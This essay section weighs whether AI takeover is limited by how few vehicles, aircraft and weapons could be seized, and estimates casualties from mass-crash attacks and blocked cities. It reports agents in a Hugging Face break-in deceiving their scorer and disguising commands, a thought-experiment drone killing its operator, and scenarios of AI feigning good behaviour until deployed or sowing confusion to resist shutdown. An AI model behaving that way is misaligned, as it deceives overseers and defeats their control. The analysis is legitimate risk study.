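A robotaxi carries passengers without a driver. When it is unclear how the car should proceed, for example at an unusual road closure, its software sends a question to a person in a remote centre. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the leading American service. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 such workers on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one worker for roughly 43 cars.

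*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on replies from seven companies, found that remote workers generally cannot steer, brake or accelerate. They provide guidance and approvals, and the software in the vehicle does the driving. Tesla's staff, however, can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped Waymo vehicle.

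In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to Markey, Interiano (2026) writes that the design of the driverless-lorry company's system prevents both staff and outsiders from remotely controlling the steering, brakes or accelerator. If a remote worker fails to answer, the lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, has found at least one case in which this safeguard failed. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman rejects the companies' distinction between advising a car and driving it, and argues that all robotaxis have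 remote drivers. He is concerned with who should answer for mistakes, but the school bus case supports him to the extent that remote advice can send a car where it should not go.

Half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas. In a letter to autonomous vehicle companies, quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), Markey warned that hostile actors who seized an overseas centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". If the companies describe their systems accurately, that is an exaggeration. Intruders in a Waymo centre could give bad answers to the cars' requests for help, or none, and could probably leave many cars stuck, but they could not steer them directly.

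Driving thousands of cars remotely would also be difficult. Messages between Waymo's cars and its overseas staff take about 250 milliseconds each way, and research that Markey's office cites suggests a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers nine metres in 300 milliseconds. An attacker who ran a program inside each car would avoid this delay and would not need an operator for each one.

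Waymo told senators that nobody can hack into its cars and drive them remotely. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* notes that this leaves open whether an attacker could tamper with the advice the cars receive. At the same hearing, Tesla's Lars Moravy said the driving controls are in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. His claim is hard to reconcile with Tesla's later statement that its staff can drive cars remotely, unless that layer can reject their commands.

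Even if these assurances are true, they depend on software that an intruder who controls the update system could usually replace. The update system is therefore a much more valuable target than the centres where staff respond to queries from the cars.

### How many stopped cars would block a city

People have disabled cars remotely on a small scale. In 2010 a man who had lost his job at a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a former colleague's account to disable more than 100 customers' cars. The dealer had fitted the cars with devices that could prevent them from starting if buyers fell behind on payments. He did this without any control over the steering or brakes.

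In a study published in *Physical Review E*, Vivek and his colleagues simulated what would happen if a hacker stopped many moving cars at once. They modeled a three-lane road on which cars follow one another and change lanes realistically, then froze a random selection of the cars. The remaining traffic crept on in about 15% of the simulations and stopped completely in about 85%. The simulations covered every proportion of hacked cars from none to all, so these figures are not forecasts.

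Traffic stopped completely when frozen cars happened to line up across every lane, leaving no gap to drive through. The probability of this depends on geometry and can be calculated without a simulation. For a road with two lanes, the study's formula reduces to:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(n²), where q = (s/L)(2 − s/L)

P is the probability that the road is blocked, n is the number of stopped cars in each lane, and L is the length of the road. The distance s is 14 metres, twice the space that one car takes up in dense traffic. If two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are less than s apart, another car cannot weave between them, and q is the probability that a given pair is that close. With n cars in each lane there are n² pairs, and the formula treats each pair as a separate chance of a blockage.

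On one kilometre of two-lane road with six stopped cars in each lane, there are 36 pairs of cars that could line up and block the road. Each pair has a probability q of about 0.028 of doing so, so the probability P that the road is blocked is a little over 60%. Six cars per kilometre in each lane is less than 5% of the number in bumper-to-bumper traffic. On a three-lane road, the same density gives a probability of only about 15%, because three stopped cars have to line up.

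The researchers then applied the full formula to a street map of Manhattan. They blocked each street at random, with the probability the formula gave for its length and number of lanes, and checked which junctions drivers could still reach from one another.

| Stopped cars per kilometre of lane | Effect in the Manhattan model |
|---|---|
| Up to about 10 | Small areas become cut off, but nearly all hospitals and fire stations remain within reach |
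| About 13 | The street network breaks into separate pieces |
| About 20 | Almost every road is blocked |
| 30 or more | Only junctions that have a hospital or fire station can reach one |

The critical density of 13 is about 10% of the cars that Manhattan's streets can hold, or about 30% of all vehicles in moderate traffic. With fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars, more than 95% of the streets stayed open. Stopped cars could still close a neighbourhood by chance, and in one run 2,500 of them blocked over 70% of the roads just south of Central Park.

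Nobody has seen a city break up in this way, so the result rests on the model. New York's accident records show at most about 30 crashes at once. The model also covers only the moment after the attack. Drivers would later push some cars aside or go around them on pavements, and tow trucks would clear others, though they would struggle to reach the worst places. But the Manhattan map could also understate the disruption, because it leaves out the queues that build up behind an obstacle, which can slow traffic to a crawl at lower densities.

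The study's findings on shared networks are the most useful for premise 3. The four largest manufacturers each accounted for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. If hackers disabled all of one manufacturer's cars during rush hour, the chance of breaking up Manhattan's street network would be over 40%. With two manufacturers, it would exceed 95%. These estimates hold only if every car from the affected manufacturers is connected, which was not true in 2019 and still isn't. Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing the cars among separate networks. With 20 networks of 5% each, an attack on any one of them would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the street network.

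Robotaxi fleets are still far below these levels. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), a German blog post relaying Bloomberg estimates, reports that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars spread over more than 860 square kilometres in the San Francisco area. Manhattan covers about 59 square kilometres, so 2,500 stopped cars there would be about 30 times as dense. But robotaxis gather where the passengers are, and real stoppages have caused trouble with far fewer cars.

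### San Francisco and Wuhan

An automated vehicle should have a minimal risk condition, a safe state it can reach when it cannot continue driving. According to Markey's office, this typically means pulling off to the side of the road. Stopping is usually sensible for a single car in light traffic, but hundreds of cars stopping at the same time can obstruct a city.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. At a dark signal, Waymo's cars are designed to stop and take turns with other drivers, but the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while a surge in these requests created a backlog. Cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion.

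Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo staff or others had to retrieve the rest, and the company knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car by hand. The requests began to pile up at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

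These numbers come from Waymo, which points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as traffic. The cars were working largely as designed. The designers had added the confirmation requests as a precaution when the fleet was small, and staff who could handle scattered requests could not handle hundreds at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

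The power cut also hit mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suggested that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately.

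A more sudden stoppage happened in Wuhan, in central China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads, according to a police officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stalled cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

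Passengers had very different experiences when they called for help. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes one who reached customer service within seconds of pressing the emergency button and was told there was a network fault. Another, in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and he had to ring the company more than 20 times.

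The cause is still uncertain. The second of these Chinese reports describes a failure of Baidu's cloud system, while an industry insider quoted by FintecDaily thought an unexpected event had probably triggered the cars' safety checks. Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details when The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) appeared in July. Officials stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April and resumed only after an industry-wide review. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan after about four months.

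No one has shown that either stoppage involved an attack, but the stoppages suggest that an attacker might be able to stop a fleet without controlling the cars' brakes. If the cars stop when they lose contact with the company, disrupting the company's computers might be enough. Engineers cannot fix this simply by programming the cars to keep going, because a car that keeps driving when its software cannot determine what to do is more dangerous than one that stops.

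### Counting the deaths from a mass crash

For deliberate crashes, the ceiling H ≤ N × h × T reduces to the number of moving cars the attacker controls, multiplied by how many people each kills before it is wrecked.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports about 4,000 cars in October and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of this year. The table assumes that half of the robotaxis are moving when the attack begins. The last row is a hypothetical group of five million private cars that share one update system. It assumes that 5% of them are moving, because a typical private car is parked about 95% of the time.

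| Fleet | Cars under control | Cars moving | Deaths if every moving car kills one person | Deaths if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 150 |
| Waymo, October 2026 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Waymo's plan for late 2027 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Private cars (hypothetical) | 5,000,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 25,000 |

Crashes kill roughly 40,000 people a year on American roads, or about 110 a day. An attack that used today's Waymo fleet to kill 2,000 people would be one of the worst in American history, but its death toll would equal only about 18 days of normal road deaths.

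That figure is too high, partly because it assumes that the attacker controls every car at once and that nobody notices in time. Many robotaxis drive slowly through city traffic, some without passengers, and the people inside them have seat belts and airbags. American police record around six million crashes a year, or about 150 for every death. Deliberate crashes would be deadlier than accidental ones, but one death per car is still a very pessimistic average.

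It is not an absolute maximum, however, because a program that looked for crowds could kill more than one person with some of its cars. On 1 January 2025 a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. Only a few cars in a fleet would be near a crowd at any moment, though.

The private cars are a much more serious threat. If every moving car killed one person, the hypothetical attack would cause as many deaths as six years of ordinary American road accidents, and it would still kill 25,000 people if only one car in ten did. During rush hour, when more cars are moving, both figures could double. Hospitals could not treat so many injured people at once, which would raise the death toll further.

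Private cars have drivers, most of whom could fight the steering or press the brake pedal. The five million cars would also include different models, and malicious code that worked on one might fail on another. Manufacturers commonly send an update to a small group of cars first, so engineers might catch a malicious one early, though this would be less likely if the code did nothing until a set time. Most of the deaths would occur within the first minute of the crashes, leaving almost no time to respond.

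The faulty security update of 2024 reached millions of computers through the company's normal channel before anyone could stop it. Vermeer and colleagues describe the same weakness in robots, writing that millions of them may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. They suggest, among other measures, allowing updates only through a cable at authorised charging stations.

### Large numbers without lasting power

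The claim in premise 3 that there are too few machines is correct for robotaxis for now, but wrong for privately owned cars wherever millions of them accept software from the same source. The sceptic then has to rely on manufacturers to guard their keys and update servers well, and outsiders have little way to check whether they do.

A mass crash could be a catastrophe, but it would be a poor way to take over. The attacker would destroy the vehicles it controlled within minutes. Survivors would leave their cars at home, engineers would shut down the update servers, and the government, police and army would still be in place and looking for whoever was responsible.

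An attacker could instead keep the cars intact and threaten to crash them. This might win concessions for a while, particularly if a small demonstration convinced the public. But people can defeat the threat by leaving their cars parked, and mechanics can disconnect the modems one car at a time. Stopping traffic would be extremely expensive in a country that moves its food and workers by road, and some people would die because ambulances and deliveries could not run.

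Vehicles would be more useful to a hostile AI as part of a larger attack than on their own. In a scenario by Vermeer and colleagues, robots and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Self-driving vehicles delay the emergency services by blocking roads, but the lasting damage comes from the attack on the tanks.

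## Aircraft, drones and military weapons under hostile control

A 70-tonne airliner cruising at 250 metres per second has about 2.2 gigajoules of kinetic energy (½ × 70,000 × 250²), roughly 11,000 times as much as a two-tonne car at 50 km/h. Burning ten tonnes of jet fuel releases around 430 gigajoules, nearly 200 times the airliner's kinetic energy. On 11 September 2001 hijackers killed almost 3,000 people with four airliners, more than a mass crash of Waymo's whole fleet today would kill even on very pessimistic assumptions.

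In the inequality H ≤ N × h × T, aircraft therefore have a very high h, and an attacker would need to reach only a few of them. T is also harder to shorten than it is for cars, because a car can usually stop where it is, while an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. On 11 September 2001, the American authorities ordered all civil aircraft to land, and clearing the airspace took about two and a half hours. For airliners, premise 3 of the sceptics' argument depends almost entirely on how well the controls are guarded.

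### The links between an airliner and the ground

Air traffic controllers give instructions to an airliner's pilots by voice or text, and the pilots carry them out. Nobody on the ground routinely flies the aircraft. It has several other connections to the outside world, but most of them don't connect to the flight controls.

| Connection | What it carries | What protects the flight controls |
|---|---|---|
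| Passenger wifi and seat screens | Films, internet access, a moving map | A separate network, which typically receives data from the flight computers but cannot send them commands |
| Text messages from controllers and the airline | Clearances, weather, new routes | The pilots, who read a new route and decide whether to accept it |
| Satellite navigation and radio beacons | Signals for working out position | Other instruments, and pilots who can fly without the signals |
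| Maintenance equipment | New software | Technicians install it on the ground, after checks on where it came from |

Pilots can disconnect the autopilot with a button under their thumb. On a Boeing 737, they then move the elevators and ailerons, the hinged surfaces that tilt the aircraft, through cables and hydraulics. On an Airbus A320, computers always interpret the pilot's side-stick movements, but the aircraft has several flight-control computers of different designs, so a flaw in one design won't necessarily disable the others. If they all fail, the pilots can still keep the aircraft roughly under control for a while with the rudder pedals and a wheel that adjusts the tail.

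In 2006 Boeing obtained a patent on an autopilot that hijackers could not switch off and that people on the ground could direct. The company has never announced an aircraft that has it. Such a system would stop a hijacker in the cabin, but it would also give remote attackers a way to control the aircraft if they could break into it.

The most common remote interference with airliners affects navigation. Since 2023, crews flying near war zones in eastern Europe and the Middle East have regularly encountered false satellite signals, which show the aircraft in the wrong place and can set off false warnings that the ground is close. These signals make the pilots' work harder and could contribute to an accident, but they do not move the controls if the crew notices and ignores the false position.

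### What hackers have demonstrated

Several security researchers have claimed to have found ways into an airliner's systems. In 2013 Hugo Teso, a Spanish security consultant and trained pilot, showed an audience in Amsterdam how a phone app could send false data to a flight management system, the computer that stores the route. He used simulation software and second-hand parts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replied that his technique did not work on certified flight equipment and could not stop a pilot from overriding the autopilot.

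Chris Roberts, an American researcher, became famous in 2015 for saying, according to an FBI agent's application for a search warrant, that he had plugged a laptop into the electronics under his seat on an aircraft and made one engine produce more thrust, so that the aircraft moved sideways. Nobody has confirmed that this happened. Boeing said its entertainment systems were isolated from the flight controls, and prosecutors never charged him over it.

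A team from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to hack a Boeing 757 parked at an airport in Atlantic City. Robert Hickey, who led the work, said in 2017 that the team had got into the aircraft's systems by radio, without touching it or getting help from an insider. The details are classified, so outsiders cannot tell which systems he meant. Boeing said the team had not hacked the flight controls.

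In 2019 Ruben Santamarta, of the security company IOActive, described flaws in Boeing 787 software, which he had found on an unprotected Boeing server. He thought an attacker might be able to use them to move from the crew's information system towards more sensitive networks. Boeing answered that other barriers would stop the attack, and Santamarta had no aircraft to test it on.

None of the four publicly demonstrated control of an airliner in flight, which is fairly good evidence that separating the networks works against skilled individuals with little money. It is weaker evidence about a state or a very capable AI system, which could study the equipment for longer, and the classified test leaves some doubt. But to repeat the Jeep experiment on an airliner, an intruder would have to get through the separated networks and also prevent two trained pilots from taking over.

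### The software that overpowered two crews

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best test of whether we can rely on pilots to take over. Nobody attacked the aircraft, but its software moved a powerful actuator based on false information, and two crews tried to stop it and failed.

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward. When the nose is already high, the engine housings add lift that tips the nose up further. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

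MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If that sensor showed too steep an angle while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, the program went through these steps:

1. It turned the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second for up to 9.3 seconds, or 2.5 degrees in all.
2. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switch, which also moves the stabiliser, MCAS stopped.
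3. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, it started again if the sensor still showed too steep an angle.

Boeing's early design let MCAS move the stabiliser only 0.6 degrees per activation. Engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development so that MCAS would also work at low speed. The stabiliser can turn roughly five degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could move it almost all the way. Because there was no limit on the number of activations, a single faulty sensor could give the program nearly full authority over the tail.

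On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain corrected it more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to counter it. The aircraft hit the Java Sea less than 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The same aircraft had developed the same fault the evening before. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor using two switches, and they flew on safely to Jakarta. So the pilots could overrule the software, but the crew of Flight 610 did not identify the problem in time amid alarms and conflicting instrument readings. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manual.

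Before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines that pilots should switch off the stabiliser's electric power in this kind of failure. The crew did so. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the electric power back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The two MCAS crashes killed 346 people in total.

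Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to unwanted stabiliser movement within about four seconds. A US House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. A crew is therefore a safeguard only if it understands what is happening, has a control that can counter it, and has enough time to use that control. The Lion Air crew never worked out what was happening, and the Ethiopian crew ran out of strength and time to counter it.

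When MCAS moved the stabiliser, the trim wheels in the cockpit visibly spun. An intruder who controlled the displays could hide an attack by showing normal readings, or wait to act until the aircraft was too low to recover. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the access this would require, but the crashes show that having a pilot aboard would not be enough to make such access harmless.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days of the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. The last of these changes would help most against an intruder's false sensor readings, since someone who could falsify one reading might also falsify two.

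### One program in 6,000 aircraft

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) reports that the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. According to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), the loss of height was limited, but 15 people reported injuries and the crew diverted to Tampa. The automation corrected the problem, unlike in the 737 MAX.

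Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need. The fault was in the elevator and aileron computer, which passes commands from the pilot's side-stick to the elevators at the tail (The Flying Engineer, 2025). European regulators warned that in the worst case the elevators could move by themselves and overload the aircraft's structure.

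The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) cites industry sources who estimated that about 6,000 jets were affected, more than half of the A320 fleet. Airlines had to change the software or replace the computer before flying passengers in them again. They did most of this over one weekend, and The Nation (Thailand) published *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* soon afterwards.

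As with cars, shared software can make N large. Suppose, for illustration, that hostile code reached all 6,000 jets and crashed the 40% that were in the air, each with 150 people on board. About 360,000 people on the aircraft would die, more than in the hypothetical attack on five million private cars.

That ceiling is much further from what an attacker could plausibly achieve. The radiation fault strikes by chance and can affect only one aircraft at a time. Hostile code would have to get past the manufacturer's tests and the regulators' reviews, and technicians would then have to install it on each aircraft. It would also have to defeat the A320's other flight-control computers, which run separately written software. Still, Scramble describes the weakness as previously unidentified, so it had passed those tests and reached thousands of aircraft unnoticed. A deliberately hidden flaw would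 probably be harder to find than an accidental one.

### Drones and their command links

Military drones have the command link that airliners lack. A crew in Nevada can fly an American MQ-9 Reaper on the other side of the world by satellite. The commands are encrypted, and if the connection fails, the aircraft follows a plan the crew loaded in advance, such as circling or flying home. Pilots usually fly small battlefield drones by radio from a few kilometres away, watching through the drone's camera.

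These links have had security failures, but listening to a link is much easier than sending commands through it. In 2009 American forces discovered that Iraqi insurgents had been recording video from Predator drones with a $26 program. The video was not encrypted, but intercepting it gave the insurgents no control over the aircraft. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas sent false satellite-navigation signals to a small unmanned helicopter. The signals made it appear to the helicopter's software that the aircraft was rising, so it began to descend, until a safety pilot took over. The team changed the helicopter's course without breaking into its command link, but it was a civilian drone, and military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate.

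Jamming a drone's link to its pilot is easier than taking it over, and both sides in Ukraine jam constantly. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connections or none. Engineers can respond by running a long optical fibre from the drone to the pilot, or by letting the drone's own software find the target. If a drone flies without a link, a distant intruder cannot take it over in flight, so the main opportunity for an attack is when its software is installed. But that software also controls more of the mission, and commanders cannot recall the drone if the software is faulty or hostile.

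Each small drone can usually be used only once and kills few people, so its h is low, but factories can make drones in very large numbers. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in wooden cabins on lorries. The Russian drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying, and unwitting workers like them would be the most useful to a hostile AI. American officials estimated that the attack destroyed about ten aircraft, so cheap machines can destroy heavily guarded ones. However, a state intelligence service with agents inside Russia needed about 18 months to prepare the attack.

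### The drone that did not kill its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a drone with orders to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. It earned points for each site, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission. In his account, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give orders.

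Newspapers around the world reported this as the result of a simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken. He had been describing a thought experiment, though he added that he considered the outcome plausible.

The reasoning behind the story is sound within limits. If a system is trained only to collect points, and a person is preventing it from collecting them, then removing the person raises the score. But the system would need a chance to discover this during training, and real weapons programmes would not normally count an operator's death as a success.

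The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence because it happened. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer in order to deceive it. She had expected to find them stealing answers to their test. The agents treated the thing that judged them as an obstacle, much as the imaginary drone did.

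But the scorer was a program. Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes the break-in as close to the course of a takeover attempt. The two main differences are that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He says that no model or past record supports such a number. The agents had no weapons, so the break-in cannot establish how a system in charge of weapons would behave.

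### Would armies hand over their weapons?

Omar Khursheed argued in August 2026 that militaries are handing AI the means of force. If he is right, governments would already have given a hostile system the authority to use force, so it would not need to break into anything.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, Ajeya Cotra argues that each country's military would come to rely on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Eventually, all of them would depend on it completely. Developers would probably train these systems in similar ways. If that training made both the American and the Chinese systems hostile to human control, she suggests, the systems might cooperate against both governments even if their goals differed.

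Other writers also expect competition to reduce human control. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons interviewed by Rodriguez, thinks militaries do not necessarily want to remove humans from decisions but may feel forced to, because the slower side would lose. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of American wars after 2030.

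The US military is adopting AI quickly. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the military struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike plans. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) mentions plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified networks. The Pentagon's new AI strategy includes seven projects meant to bring results within months, according to The Nation (2026), whose reporter thinks the strategy treats procedural safeguards as obstacles to speed.

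These are mostly tools for analysis and planning. They influence which targets people choose to strike but do not give software command of the aircraft and missiles. Khursheed's claim is well supported if "the means of force" includes the information commanders act on, but much less so if it means the weapons themselves.

Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, disputes the stronger version in Steckler (2026), *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. He takes the summer's break-ins seriously but doubts that they foreshadow an AI defeating armies. As he sees it, an AI would need some combination of three approaches:

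- seizing weapons that the military already has, most likely drones and other systems under AI control
- building its own weapons, in factories that it controls or with people it has persuaded to work for it
- getting armed forces not to fight, by persuading or threatening their leaders, or by controlling something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal

Most of Steckler's evidence concerns seizing existing weapons. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Its thousands of aircraft, tanks and guns are generally guarded, operated by people and not connected to the internet. He was personally responsible for about $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones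 mostly have human pilots and use narrow software rather than general-purpose models, and somebody has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

Steckler also thinks the military would be slow to replace its existing equipment with equipment that an AI could command. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, three decades after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986, but Congress spent years blocking its later attempts to retire the plane. Steckler adds that a takeover would require several unlikely steps, and because their probabilities multiply, the whole is less likely than any one of them.

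His evidence about present equipment is strong, and he has commanded that equipment. It supports premise 3 better than comparable evidence about cars does, because the army's helicopters do not accept software from a distant server while parked. But an offline machine can still depend on networked computers. In January 2009 a computer worm called Conficker infected the French navy's internal network, and newspapers reported that some Rafale fighters stayed on the ground because they could not download their flight plans. AI agents that manage maintenance and supplies, which Foreign Policy predicts militaries will adopt in the next few years, could delay spare parts and fuel. That might weaken an army for a while, but it would not give the AI control of the army's weapons.

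The historical examples are more doubtful. War can greatly speed up bureaucracies that are slow in peacetime. American factories built roughly 300,000 military aircraft between 1940 and 1945, and in Ukraine small drones went from a supplementary weapon to one of the main causes of casualties in about three years. If Cotra and Scharre are right about competition, an arms race with China might have some of the same effect without a war.

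A more basic disagreement is about how an AI would gain control. Guards and disconnected networks keep out intruders, but they don't protect against a system that the military itself has installed. Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* describes an AI that behaves well and waits while people deploy it everywhere. Soldiers would start it up each morning and load the drones for it. Somebody would have to notice the danger before deployment to stop this, and that may be difficult. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about humans using AI to seize power, but it also considers that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. It recommends that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden flaw does not affect all of them. Cotra's point about similar training suggests that this would help less than it seems.

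Steckler answers that the military is unlikely to hand over enough control. Cotra's essays set out the view he disputes, but they came out before his work and so don't address his evidence about equipment. Both could be right about different periods, since little of today's arsenal is open to seizure and nobody knows how much of the 2040 arsenal will be.

### Wrong information and false orders

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, is less worried about autonomous armed drones than about generals who trust AI tools too much, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. An AI that analyses intelligence has no authority over weapons, but it can influence which targets are struck if the people with that authority usually accept its conclusions.

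Much simpler software has already contributed to deaths that trained crews had the means to prevent. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen aboard. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. As with the 737 MAX, the crews did not have enough time or reliable information to prevent the deaths.

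An AI might also falsify the information on purpose. Cotra found that in about 7% of the records from the Hugging Face break-in, an agent had disguised one command as another. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and most of these attempts were small tests, relatively easy to spot. But human overseers might read the same records, and they could be misled too.

Building a separate arsenal would be much slower than misleading people who already have one. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that takeover scenarios treat the physical world like a chessboard on which the cleverer player always wins. Moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and secretly preparing a coordinated global attack would be extremely difficult. Small drones are a partial exception, since workshops can assemble them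 from commercial parts, but even many thousands would not hold territory against an army.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. No army could replace most of its equipment that quickly, so a takeover that soon could hardly depend on seizing an automated arsenal. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects powerful AI to commandeer robots. Few capable robots would exist within a year, however, so an AI would have to rely far more on new weapons or on people.

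Less than two weeks after Steckler published his essay, Christiano said an AI might keep armed forces from acting against it by recruiting human allies and setting people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut the AI down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

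Past coups provide some evidence about how soldiers behave in such confusion. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building even though the coup's leaders included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. The coup collapsed within three days. In Turkey in July 2016, many of the soldiers who took part in an attempted coup later said their officers had told them it was an exercise. The attempt failed within a day, after President Erdoğan appeared on television by video call on a presenter's phone and asked people to go out into the streets. An AI system able to block that call, or to fake one telling people to stay at home, could have kept the soldiers obeying for longer.

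## Power grids, water systems and factories under hostile control

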